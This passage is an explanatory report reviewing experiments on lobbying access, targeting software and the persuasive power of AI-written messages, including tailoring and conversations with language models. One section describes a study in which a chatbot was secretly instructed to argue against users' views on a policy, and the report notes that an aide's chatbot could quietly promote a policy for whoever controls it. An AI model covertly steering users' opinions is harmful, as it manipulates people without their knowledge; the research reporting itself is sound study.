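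The emails didn't say that the visitors had given to the representative they wanted to meet. Offices may have hoped for a future donation or assumed that donors knew or cared more about the issue, but Kalla and Broockman couldn't tell which. Whatever the reason, a group with no donors can't honestly use the donor label.

Both sides of the argument about AI tools can find support in these results. More than four in ten offices agreed to meet ordinary constituents after at most two emails, so a small group that knows whom to ask has a fair chance of some kind of hearing. But 48 of the 55 meetings that offices offered to constituents were with junior or mid-level staff, and software that finds the right office would not change how senior those staff are.

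Donors may have no advantage with more routine requests. In 2019, researchers asked 1,392 local governments in five large states for a week of a council member's emails. Writers who called themselves frequent political donors got replies about one percentage point less often than those who called themselves frequent voters, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Citing the state's records law and mentioning a lawyer raised the reply rate by nine points. The donor finding is consistent with the congressional result, because the law requires governments to answer records requests, and staff can do so without using the council member's time.

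Liu studied real lobbying, using reports that lobbyists for foreign clients filed between 1998 and 2019. A machine-learning model sorted their requests to meet members of Congress or their staff into successes and failures. Lobbyists made requests almost exclusively to legislators they had given money to. Donors succeeded more often than non-donors, but only with legislators of their own party who had similar views. Liu doesn't claim that the donations caused this, since lobbyists may both donate to and meet with legislators who are their friends. Random assignment rules out that explanation for Kalla and Broockman's result, but their experiment covered only one party, and the emails presented the visitors as part of each representative's base, so it doesn't show whether a donor could get a meeting with an opponent.

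Access depends on more than money. *Access for all* (2024) combined records of lobbyists' door passes to the European Parliament with the meetings that members reported. Lobbying teams with a balance of men and women were more likely to get access, and contact was easier when a lobbyist and a member shared a gender or nationality. Profiles of members could therefore help a firm choose which lobbyist to send, as well as which member to approach. A firm with 50 lobbyists could use this information more easily than a charity with one.

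### What a lobbyist's briefing achieves

Kalla and Broockman's experiment provides almost no evidence about whether the meetings changed what representatives did. The bill never came to a vote, and only nine of the 191 representatives cosponsored it during the study. The cosponsorship rate was the same in both groups, and several of the cosponsors came from offices that had never answered the emails.

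The study could not have detected even a large effect of meetings on cosponsorship. Suppose that meeting a senior official raised the chance of cosponsorship by 20 percentage points. Calling the visitors donors raised the chance of such a meeting by only about 13 points, so it would have raised the chance of cosponsorship by less than 3 points, which is fewer than two of the 64 offices.

The four experiments by Camp and colleagues tested the second step more directly. Each lobbyist gave randomly chosen legislators policy information, such as a bill's legal background, cost and benefits. The researchers then checked who publicly supported the measure.

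| Experiment | What the lobbyist did | Sign of support | Without the briefing | With the briefing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southern state, 2016 | A citizen advocate briefed legislators in person on veterans' bills | Cosponsorship | 16.3% | 13.5% |
| Northern state, 2016 | A college's lobbyist emailed a briefing on education funding | Tweet | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| Northern state, 2017 | The same lobbyist emailed and posted a briefing | Tweet | 3.4% | 2.4% |
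| Northern state, 2018 | The president of a trade association emailed about student aid | Tweet | 0% | 0% |

None of the differences is statistically distinguishable from zero. In the three northern experiments, hardly anyone tweeted in either group. The 2.9 and 1.4 percent in the first of them represent six and three cases of public support. The results of the first two still suggest that the briefings didn't raise the rate of tweeting by more than 2 or 3 percentage points. But a briefing on a budget item might persuade a legislator who never thinks of tweeting about it, so tweets may be a poor measure of persuasion. The lobbyist did tell the researchers, however, that a supportive tweet would be a big win.

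The comparison groups were also exposed to some lobbying. In 2016 and 2017, every legislator in the northern experiments got an email asking for a supportive tweet, and only the briefing varied. In 2018, the comparison group heard nothing from the association's president, but dozens of colleges were lobbying the legislature on student aid around the same time.

The southern experiment is more informative because the lobbyist met legislators face to face and cosponsorship was fairly common. He was a disabled veteran who had interned in the legislature and knew many of its members. He met 22 of the 24 legislators assigned to him and briefed each on four bills chosen at random from a set of 16. After adjustment for differences between the bills, the estimated effect of a briefing on cosponsorship was −1.2 points, with a standard error of 2.1. The true average effect could plausibly lie between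 −5 and +3 points.

A member of the legislature's own staff gave other legislators the same information. They cosponsored 26.7 percent of the bills the staffer briefed them on, over 10 percentage points more than the comparison group. But by chance, the staffer's briefings had covered two popular bills unusually often. Adjusting for this reduces the gain to 4.0 points, with a standard error of 3.1, so the plausible range is −2 to +10, which includes zero. Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators trust a nonpartisan staffer more than a lobbyist. They may be right, but the adjusted gap between the two messengers is only about 5 points and could also be due to chance.

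An experiment the year before makes the staffer's effect more credible. The same staffer gave similar briefings in the same legislature, and they raised cosponsorship by about 5 points. *Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer 2018) found that information had the most effect on bills that legislators were already inclined to support. Briefings also worked better when combined with cues from colleagues.

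Officials seem to respond to policy information, at least from people they regard as neutral. That condition weakens the idea that a small group mainly needs to bring the right facts to the right office. The veterans' advocate had good facts, personal connections and a popular cause, and there is no sign that his briefings helped.

### Dinners, phone calls and polls

Where a lobbyist meets a legislator may matter as much as the information the lobbyist provides. Grose, Lopez and colleagues (2022), in *Social Lobbying*, report an experiment in which a lobbying firm randomly divided a state's legislators into three groups. The firm requested office meetings with one group and meetings at a local restaurant with another, and left the third alone. At both kinds of meeting, the lobbyist asked the legislator or an aide to support a policy and say so on social media.

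Public support for the policy was more than 25 percentage points higher among legislators in the restaurant group than in either of the other groups, according to the researchers' summary in Good Authority, *When lobbyists and legislators socialize, lobbyists are more likely to get what they want*. Camp and colleagues put the study's effect at 12 points. Averaging a 25-point effect in restaurants with no effect in offices would give about 12 points, which may explain the difference. The estimate is imprecise because the experiment took place in California, which has only 120 legislators, so each group had about 40 members. One of the researchers is also a partner at a lobbying firm.

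Office meetings made no clear difference, which fits the results from the other two states. Dinners worked best with legislators whose views were already close to the group's. They may have led these legislators to publicly post views they already held in private, which is a real change in behaviour but a smaller one than changing sides.

In a survey by the same researchers, 90 percent of 316 lobbyists in ten states said they had lobbied lawmakers in at least one social setting. If dinners work and office briefings don't, software that prepares better briefings will matter less than whether lobbyists can pay for dinners and officials will accept the invitations.

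Calls from voters have also changed what legislators do. In a Michigan experiment, a consulting firm phoned constituents of randomly chosen state legislators, briefly described an anti-bullying bill, and connected those who supported it directly to their legislator's office. Legislators assigned to receive calls were 11 to 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill, according to LSE's *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (2015). More calls didn't clearly help. *Writing your representatives*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that legislators in different groups received 22, 33 or 65 calls, and that the effect was if anything weaker at 65. The post also describes an earlier experiment in New Hampshire, in which about three messages per legislator raised support by 20 points.

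Camp and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan (2020) that compared phone calls to state legislators from an interest group's employee with calls from constituents. The employee's calls did not make legislators more likely to support the group's bill, but there was some evidence that constituents' calls did.

In New Mexico, survey results alone changed how legislators voted. In 2008, Butler and Nickerson, in *Can learning constituency opinion affect how legislators vote?*, surveyed 10,690 residents about the governor's spending proposals and gave a random half of the legislature the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely to vote the way their constituents wanted. A lobbyist could poll every district and pass on only the helpful results. However, not every legislator would read them. Kalla (2018), in *Understanding and Reducing Bias among Political and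 Social Elites*, concluded from a field experiment that most state legislators don't care about learning public opinion.

These results suggest that a targeting tool may be more useful for deciding which districts to mobilise than for booking meetings. That would help groups with many members, but also anyone who can pay to find supporters. The Michigan callers believed in the bill, but most probably wouldn't have phoned if a firm hadn't called them first.

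### Influence before the vote

Most of these experiments began after the bill's contents were largely settled. Camp and colleagues suggest that lobbying may have more effect earlier, when legislators are drafting bills and deciding which to take up.

Butler and Miller's analysis of records from Colorado, Nebraska and Wisconsin supports this. Lobbying didn't appear to change how committee members voted on a bill, but it strongly predicted which bills reached the agenda. Lobbying against a bill predicted the outcome especially well. These findings also fit the model of a contact's value, in which the friendly committee chair's main power was to find room for a bill.

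The study doesn't prove that lobbying caused these outcomes. Groups may lobby for bills that already have good prospects, and a bill that many organisations oppose may fail simply because it is unpopular. But opponents have little reason to spend money on a bill that is already dying, which would make lobbying look less effective than it is.

Lobbyists may also want something other than legislation. *Foreign influence in US politics* (Grotteria, Miller and Naaraayanan, 2024) compiles records of more than 230,000 meetings between foreign countries' lobbyists and American officials from 2000 to 2018. Countries that held more meetings received more foreign aid. When a country's lobbyists met a legislator more often, companies from that country also received larger subsidies in the legislator's state or district.

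Countries that already receive a lot of aid have more reason to lobby, so the link between lobbying and aid could run in either direction. For subsidies, the researchers used the deaths of legislators, which have nothing to do with a company's prospects. They compared subsidised foreign companies in the same area, some from countries that had met with the legislator who died and some from countries that had not. After the death, the connected companies' chance of a subsidy fell by 5 percentage points relative to the others, and the amount they received fell by 70 percent.

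This is good evidence that the legislator mattered to those companies, but weaker evidence that the meetings did. A senator who admires Japan might enjoy meeting its representatives and also help Japanese car makers find sites in her state. Her death would end both the meetings and the help, even if no meeting had influenced her. To separate the effect of the meetings from that of the legislator, researchers would need meetings that started or stopped for a reason unrelated to the legislator's own interests.

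Officials may do more for interest groups when the public is paying less attention. *Special Interest Groups Versus Voters and the Political Economics of Attention* (2024) examined 666 votes in the US House between 2005 and 2018. Representatives who received more money from groups opposed to their constituents' position were more likely to vote against that position. The link was stronger when events such as natural disasters distracted the public from politics.

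The timing of disasters doesn't depend on votes in Congress, so it works a little like random assignment. But donors often give to members who agree with them, and such a member might vote her own convictions while voters are distracted. The study therefore shows that inattention weakens the link between representatives and voters, but not that the money changed anyone's mind. It also suggests that persuadability can vary from week to week, which a fixed score for each official would not capture.

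### What random contacts can't show

In the experiments on briefings, researchers chose at random which legislators to contact so that the comparison would be fair. The results therefore estimate the average uplift across legislators. Lobbyists choose whom to contact carefully, and a targeting tool is supposed to help them choose better, so they need to know the uplift for the few people worth approaching.

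In the first northern experiment, Camp and colleagues excluded a handful of party leaders because the lobbyist was unwilling to risk not contacting them. The 2018 experiment excluded chamber leaders and the heads of key committees. The results therefore provide little evidence about contacts with the most powerful members.

An average can also hide large differences. Camp and colleagues point out that the same message may appeal to some legislators and put off others. Here are three invented legislatures of 100 members each, in which a lobbyist has time for 20 contacts.

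| How members respond to a contact | Average uplift | Extra supporters from 20 random contacts | Extra supporters from the best 20 contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody responds | 0 points | 0 | 0 |
| 20 gain 20 points, 80 lose 5 points | 0 points | 0 | 4 |
| 20 gain 20 points, 80 don't respond | 4 points | 0.8 | 4 |

Even a perfect targeting tool gains no supporters in the first legislature. In the second, contacting everyone produces no net gain, but a tool that finds the right 20 members gains four supporters. An experiment that estimated only the average effect could not distinguish these two legislatures, however large it was. It could also easily miss the effect in the third, because with 100 legislators contacted, 100 left alone and 10 percent support to begin with, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points, twice the true average effect.

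So the null results are consistent both with well-chosen contacts working and with no legislator responding at all. Someone selling a targeting tool would need separate evidence that it finds the right people before dismissing the experiments on the grounds that the lobbyists contacted the wrong ones.

The staff briefings and the restaurant meetings both worked best with legislators who already leaned towards the proposal, and this is the best clue about who responds to access. If that pattern holds more widely, an official's predicted position would also roughly indicate how much access would change what she does, at least for acts such as cosponsoring a bill or posting in support. Software can already predict positions, but so can experienced lobbyists, so we would still need evidence that the software improves on their judgment.

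### An experiment that would test targeting

To test a targeting tool, researchers would have to randomise contact among the officials it picks as well as among those it passes over. The experiment could work like this:

1. Before lobbying starts on a bill, the software and an experienced lobbyist each make a list of legislators to approach, without seeing the other's list.
2. Researchers sort the legislators into four groups: those on both lists, only the software's, only the lobbyist's, or neither.
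3. In each group, a random half receive an invitation to meet the same lobbyist about the bill. The rest hear nothing from the lobbyist.
4. Researchers record who accepts, and who later cosponsors the bill, works on an amendment or votes for it.

They could then calculate how much the software's choices add:

gain from targeting = uplift among legislators the software picked − uplift among the others

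The legislators on the software's list but not the lobbyist's would be the most informative group. If they responded more than legislators on neither list, the software would have found persuadable people whom the lobbyist overlooked. If they also responded more than legislators on only the lobbyist's list, a newcomer with the software might choose whom to lobby better than a veteran would.

The researchers should compare everyone they invited with everyone they didn't, including people who declined, because legislators who accept may have been friendlier from the start. They could then work out the effect of the meeting itself:

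effect of a meeting = effect of an invitation ÷ share of invited legislators who met the lobbyist

If invitations raised support by 3 points and 30 percent of the invited legislators came, the meetings raised support among those who came by an average of 10 points. This assumes that an invitation has no effect on legislators who decline it and that nobody in the comparison group gets a meeting. The calculation separates access from influence, so researchers can distinguish a tool that only finds legislators who like meetings from one that finds legislators who are open to persuasion.

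Such an experiment would have to be large. Suppose that 30 percent of legislators would support a bill without an invitation, and that invitations raise support by 10 points among the software's picks and not at all among the others. Even with just these two groups, equal in size, researchers would need about 2,600 legislators for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The United States has more than 7,000 state legislators, so the experiment is possible, but it would have to span many states. Using several bills per legislator would help, though one person's decisions on similar bills provide less information than the same number of decisions by different people.

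Lobbyists would also resist leaving out their best prospects. The veterans' experiment suggests a way around this, because every legislator assigned to the advocate was due to get a briefing and only the choice of bills was random. A lobbyist who insists on seeing a party leader could still choose at random which of a client's bills to raise.

It is harder to stop legislators from influencing one another. Cohen and Li, in *The Micro-Geography of Persuasion*, used the random assignment of seats in the US Senate and found that close neighbours shifted each other's votes by 11.9 percentage points. The effect disappeared beyond about 20 feet. Influence on this scale would make it harder to compare invited and uninvited legislators. Researchers could reduce this by inviting or leaving out whole clusters of colleagues, but they would then need even more legislators.

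Moravecz (2026) describes an experiment that contacts every member of the European Parliament twice, with randomly varied requests, to see whether members engage more when a request offers public visibility. The experiment measures engagement with the request, so it tests access. An experiment on targeting would also have to track what members do afterwards.

If a lobbying firm ran such an experiment on its own contacts and found that its software worked, it would have a commercial reason to keep the results private.

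## Does tailoring a message make it more persuasive?

Lobbyists can use AI software to write a different argument for each official, but tailoring an argument does not necessarily make it more persuasive. Almost all the evidence comes from experiments on voters, which address three separate questions: whether AI messages persuade people, whether tailoring the messages increases their effect, and whether sending them to carefully chosen people does.

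An invented example shows why the answers can differ. A lobby has one message about jobs and another about health. The table shows how many percentage points each message would add to support in three possible legislatures, each with half its members rural and half urban.

| Legislature | Jobs message, rural members | Jobs message, urban members | Health message, rural members | Health message, urban members |
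|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone responds alike | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Rural members respond more | 10 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Each group prefers a different message | 10 | 2 | 2 | 10 |

Sending everyone the jobs message raises support by an average of 6 points in each of the three legislatures. If rural members respond more to both messages, the lobby should contact them first, but it has no reason to tailor the message, because the jobs message works best on everyone. Tailoring helps only in the last legislature, where it raises the average effect from 6 points to 10.

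### Cambridge Analytica and the first careful tests

Worries about political microtargeting grew after the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica worked for Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign. Hackenburg and Margetts recount in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (2024) that the firm used Facebook data from 50 million voters to target political advertisements. It advertised that it had more than 5,000 data points on each of 230 million American adults.

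Britain's Information Commissioner, who investigated how the firm handled personal data, reported in 2020 that this figure may have been exaggerated. The firm had mostly used widely available methods, and some of its own staff doubted the reliability of its predictions. The investigation did not measure whether the advertisements changed votes, which would have required comparing them with untargeted advertisements shown to similar people.

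Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues made this kind of comparison in *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting* (2023). They first tested messages on the public to learn which worked best on which kinds of people. They then randomly divided over 5,000 participants into four groups, according to a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. One group got messages picked to suit characteristics such as their age, gender and party. Another got messages picked at random, a third got the message that had done best overall, and a control group got only plain facts.

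The microtargeted messages were about 70 percent more persuasive than the alternatives on average, but most of the advantage came from one of the two policies, which concerned immigration. Targeting on several attributes at once did no better than targeting on one, which is what David Rand, one of the researchers, meant when he told MIT News, "We didn't find much evidence that microtargeting works." A campaign that knew only each voter's party might therefore do as well as one with detailed profiles.

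The method also depended on testing the messages on a large number of people beforehand. A lobby could do this with voters, but there are too few committee chairs for this kind of testing.

### Messages that AI writes for one reader

A language model can write a new message for each person without any such testing. In an example from the University of Oxford (2024), a liberal 28-year-old woman with a degree and no religion would receive a very different message than a religious, conservative 61-year-old man who finished only high school would.

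Hackenburg and Margetts tested tailored messages on 8,587 people using OpenAI's GPT-4. Participants gave facts about themselves, and the model immediately wrote each a message of about 200 words on one of four issues. Some messages used between one and nine of the reader's real attributes, and others used false ones. A third kind was the best message GPT-4 could write without knowing anything about the reader. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of message added to support, compared with no message.

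| Issue | Untailored | Tailored correctly | Tailored wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.37 | 8.02 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.94 | 7.29 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 8.37 | 5.62 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 1.07 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Weighted average | 6.20 | 4.83 | 3.12 |

On average, tailored messages were slightly less persuasive than untailored ones, though the difference could be due to chance. The result is roughly consistent with tailoring doing anything from lowering persuasion by 3.6 points to raising it by 0.9, so a large benefit from this method is unlikely. Messages tailored to nine attributes did no better than messages tailored to one.

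Hackenburg and Margetts suggest two kinds of explanation. GPT-4 may have represented the views of groups such as older Democrats crudely, and written stereotyped messages that put them off. If so, tailoring could work better with newer models that represent people more accurately. But the strongest argument for a policy may also be much the same for everyone, in which case even a perfect profile would add little.

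Wrong tailoring was costly. Messages based on false attributes were 3.08 points less persuasive on average than untailored ones, so a lobbyist who isn't sure of a profile may do better to ignore it. The profile has to be right often enough for the gains to outweigh the losses:

break-even accuracy = loss from wrong tailoring ÷ (loss from wrong tailoring + gain from correct tailoring)

If correct tailoring added 1 point, the profile would have to be right about 75 percent of the time (3.08 ÷ 4.08) for tailoring to break even. If it added 3 points, the profile would have to be right just over half the time. The loss from a wrong profile could be larger with officials than in this experiment, because a senator who receives a letter based on a mistaken view of her religion may also remember who sent it.

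Other experiments on tailoring have had mixed results. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that AI messages changed attitudes by 2.5 to 4 percentage points, but microtargeted messages were not demonstrably more persuasive than a single generic one. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), correctly personalised appeals raised more money for charity than generic appeals in one study but not in another. Falsely personalised appeals did worse than generic ones in both.

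The most favourable evidence comes from *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024), which found small but consistent benefits across four studies from matching political advertisements to people's personalities. It estimated that well-matched advertisements would persuade an extra 2,490 people out of every 100,000. However, this estimate counts people as persuaded if they rated an advertisement as persuasive, and people can admire an advertisement without changing their minds. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) therefore treats the two as separate outcomes. It describes earlier experiments in which changing a chatbot's personality or emotional language affected people's trust and empathy without consistently changing what they gave to charity.

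### Facts matter more than profiles

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, compared tailoring with other ways to make AI more persuasive. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models, and rated their agreement with a position before and after. The researchers tried three ways of personalising the conversations:

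- They gave the model the participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it.
- They trained models on past conversations along with data about the people in them, including age, gender and party.
- They trained a second model to predict how much each possible reply would persuade a particular person, and used the reply with the highest score.

Personalising messages increased their persuasive effect by 0.43 percentage points on average, with a plausible range of 0.22 to 0.64. No method of personalising added more than 1 point. Several other changes had much larger effects.

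| Change | Added persuasion, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Personalising the conversation | 0.43 |
| Using ten times more computing power to train the model | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Choosing the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies, with open-source models | 2.32 |
| Having a conversation instead of sending a 200-word message | 2.94 to 3.60 |

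Models were more persuasive when they made more claims that could be checked. Each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points, so two more claims were associated with a larger gain than tailoring the message to a listener's profile. Prompts based on psychological theories, such as reframing an issue to fit the listener's moral values, did worse than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. The changes that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

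The 0.43 points measure what a model gains from having a profile before the conversation starts. A chatbot can also adapt as it talks. Olejnik (2026), in *Weaponising AI*, imagines one that learns during a chat that a voter cares more about schools than public transport, and changes its argument about housing to match. A lobbyist does much the same in a meeting by asking what worries the member. The unpersonalised versions could also adapt in this way, so the experiments don't show how much it adds.

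### How AI compares with skilled humans

AI-written messages were already about as persuasive as human ones in 2024. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) showed 25,982 Americans messages of roughly 150 to 250 words, written by researchers or by one of 24 language models, in *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion*. No model significantly outperformed the human writers, and some small models did about as well as the largest. A lobby that wants only competent letters may therefore not need the most advanced AI.

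Newer models are more persuasive in conversation than even expert humans. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000, but AI still changed opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than they did. It beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points and members of the public by 8.2.

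The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their past conversations. This reduced the AI's lead to 4.1 points. The AI lost its lead over these coached debaters only when the researchers slowed it down and made it write as briefly as a person. Debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI had produced 294 words almost instantly. With the limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37.

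That matters because lobbyists rarely get the conditions in which AI does best. A one-page brief has no room for 37 claims, and a lobbyist in a 15-minute meeting can speak only so fast. AI could still help the lobbyist prepare, and a small charity might welcome briefs as persuasive as a champion debater's. But an advantage that comes from writing quickly in a long text conversation would mostly disappear.

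Most of the effect also fades. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A bill can easily take that long to reach a vote. A lobbyist might get around this by asking a newly persuaded member to cosponsor the bill straight away, since a public commitment is harder to drop than an opinion.

A longer conversation isn't always more persuasive than a simpler message. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compared a chatbot with campaign videos of 30 to 60 seconds, using 5,267 participants. The chatbot was no more persuasive than the videos, though it used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is now an old model.

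### Changing minds and prompting action

Lobbyists usually want officials to do something, such as cosponsor a bill, and a message that changes officials' opinions may not be the best way to get them to act. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI models asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions and support the organisations behind them. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address.

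The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. But the versions that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures. Focusing on facts about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures, although it still added 16.2 points. A strategy that let the model combine all the others added 23.7 points.

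Across the 15 versions tested in the first experiment, the correlation between effects on opinions and effects on signing was only 0.05. With so few versions, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5. Researchers therefore can't safely assume that a more persuasive argument will produce more action, although the experiment doesn't prove that the two are unrelated.

Conversations changed opinions mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, but increased signing mainly among those who did. The same may be true of legislators, since the staff briefings and restaurant meetings in the previous section worked best with members who already leaned towards the proposal. The most useful message for a friendly member might make the next step easy, for example with a draft amendment and a deadline, instead of giving more reasons to agree.

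AI can also beat professionals at getting people to act. In the last of the experiments with expert humans, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised donations by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. However, people risk little by signing a petition or giving away a few pence, while a legislator who defies her party could lose a committee seat.

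### Getting anyone to listen

In most of these experiments, researchers paid people to talk to an AI about politics. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. The researchers built a general-purpose assistant and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants who already used AI could import a file of their preferences, so the assistant started with some knowledge of them.

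After four weeks of ordinary use, the researchers secretly told some of the assistants to argue against their users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Attitudes to this policy should be fairly easy to change, since even randomly chosen messages changed them in the experiments by Tappin and colleagues.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion changed attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations. In another group, a single conversation in which a chatbot openly challenged people's views on the policy changed attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. If the policy had been on a ballot, these effects would have amounted to about 1 and 21 percentage points.

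Covert persuasion failed partly because the subject seldom came up. The assistant mentioned universal basic income in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and four in ten participants never saw a mention, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the platform. The messages also had little effect on people who did see them, which Velez and colleagues estimate at 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The covert arguments were short, with a median of 54 words naming the policy per conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat. Participants also noticed a slant, and rated the assistant as more biased than others did.

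For lobbyists, the closest equivalent to getting people to raise a subject is getting access to policymakers. Even a well-tailored case has no effect if the office doesn't read it. However, legislative aides may use chatbots differently from the voters in this experiment. An aide who asks a chatbot to summarise bills all day would give it far more chances to promote a policy, though nobody appears to have tested this. It would mainly benefit whoever controlled the chatbot's instructions.

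An ordinary chatbot may have little influence on people's policy views unless it is instructed to take a side. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found no detectable change in people's views when they discussed a policy with a model that had no such instruction. When the researchers told a model to argue one side, views shifted by more than 10 percentage points.

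### Choosing the recipient

Few AI persuasion experiments have tested whether choosing recipients makes messages more persuasive, because they usually assign messages to people at random. The labour group's canvassing described earlier suggests that it can, but the group needed experiments on voters to find out which ones to canvass. The AI experiments offer some clues by showing which participants responded most.

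The petition experiments suggest that if the goal is to change opinions, the best recipients are people who don't yet agree, but if the goal is to collect signatures, they are supporters who haven't signed.

The covert persuasion experiment shows that a tool can correctly predict who will be easiest to reach without identifying who will be easiest to persuade. Velez and colleagues used participants' past conversations to predict who would give the assistant the most openings to discuss universal basic income. The third with the highest predictions had an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the lowest third, but their attitudes changed no more than the lowest third's. A lobbying tool could likewise pick out the offices most willing to read its messages rather than those easiest to persuade.

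Hackenburg and Margetts review earlier research which found that different groups respond to many political messages in broadly similar ways. This limits the gains from both tailoring messages and choosing recipients. In their own experiment, the effect of tailored messages didn't differ significantly by gender, education, party or religion, but people aged 46 and over responded more than younger people.

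### What carries over to officials

Legislators know more about politics than most survey participants. In the experiments with expert humans, AI's lead was modestly smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew relatively little (7.0 points). Aldahoul and colleagues found no difference in AI's effect by news consumption or interest in politics. But committee staff who have spent ten years on drug pricing are much better informed than a survey participant who follows the news. A member may know no more than a voter about an obscure amendment outside her committee's work, so messages might have more effect there.

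Officials also have people to check what they hear. An aide can look up a suspicious figure, and an opposing lobbyist will point out a false one. In the experiments with expert humans, by contrast, participants could barely tell when a persuader was inaccurate. The correlation between the share of false claims and the sense that the other side had "lied or made things up" was only 0.05. Making as many claims as possible is therefore riskier with a congressional office, especially for a lobbyist who needs to return.

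Knowing that someone is trying to influence them may not protect officials much. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies in which political advertisements tailored to people's personalities kept their advantage even when shown with a warning. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found that people responded similarly to the same policy message whether or not it carried an AI label. These studies used voters, who usually have no reason to care who sent a message, whereas officials often do because they may depend on the sender for help with other bills.

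Party affiliation is probably the greatest obstacle to persuading legislators. Aldahoul and colleagues found that participants moved less when AI argued against their own party's position, even though nobody could punish them for changing their minds. Legislators who break with their party can lose campaign support, committee seats or the next primary.

The strongest reason to expect tailoring to work better on officials than on voters is that lobbyists can study officials one by one. The voter experiments mostly tailored messages to broad characteristics such as age and religion, which are poor guides to what would change someone's mind about NATO. A lobbyist may know that a bill would close a factory in a legislator's district, that she promised a veterans' group to protect its funding, and that her aide doubts the official cost estimate. Other legislators may need different facts. Tailoring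 would then mean finding the most relevant evidence for each legislator, which fits the finding that facts persuade better than psychological techniques.

The experiment in New Mexico gives this argument some support, because survey results from legislators' own districts changed how they voted. But the comparison group received no survey results. To show that tailoring helped, the researchers would also have had to give some legislators statewide survey results.

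Tailoring is also riskier when the audience is small. Voters seldom compare the advertisements they see, but legislators on the same committee talk to each other. If a lobbyist writes to a rural member that a bill will cut regulation and to an urban member that it will strengthen regulation, the committee chair may see both letters. Emphasising different facts to each member is safer than making incompatible promises.

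### Experiments on officials

No published experiment appears to have tested AI persuasion on officials or their staff. Researchers have tested messages from humans on legislators, and a few of these experiments varied the messages' content.

The closest test of tailoring is an email experiment by Purtle, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data*. A university researcher sent two emails about child maltreatment to 6,509 state legislators. One group got national figures, another got figures for their own state, and a third got state figures plus the cost of maltreatment to the state's public services. The emails linked to a one-page policy brief with the same kind of information.

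| Content of the first email | Share of emails opened |
|---|---|
| National figures | 18.5% |
| State figures | 14.8% |
| State figures and costs to the state | 22.8% |

State figures alone did no better than national ones, and appeared to do slightly worse. Adding the costs raised the open rate among Democrats but not Republicans. It did not make legislators more likely to click through to the brief or ask to speak to the researcher.

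Even the increase in email opens is uncertain. Purtle and colleagues assigned whole states to each version so that legislators who work together wouldn't compare different emails. With only 50 states, one group could by chance include states whose legislators open more email. The differences were no longer statistically significant in analyses that accounted for similarities between legislators in the same state.

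The result for Republicans suggests that profiles built from what officials say can mislead. In an earlier survey, state legislators, especially Republicans, called local data and economic evidence extremely important. Software that used those answers would have recommended sending Republicans the version with costs, which would have gained nothing.

Tailoring may do more to get a reply than to persuade. *Getting a High Heel in the Door* reports a field experiment in which some lobbying requests to state legislators signalled that constituents were mobilising. The signal doubled male legislators' chance of responding and effectively closed the gap with female legislators. A lobby with many supporters could therefore get more replies from male legislators by mentioning them. However, a reply is only the start of access, and the result doesn't show that any legislator changed position.

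Staff and legislators may also want different formats. *Strategies for effective dissemination of research to United States policymakers* describes a study in which state policymakers found four styles of policy brief on the same topic equally understandable and credible, but how useful they found each one depended on its style and on their job. A lobbyist could reasonably send an aide and a legislator different documents without knowing anything about either one's personality.

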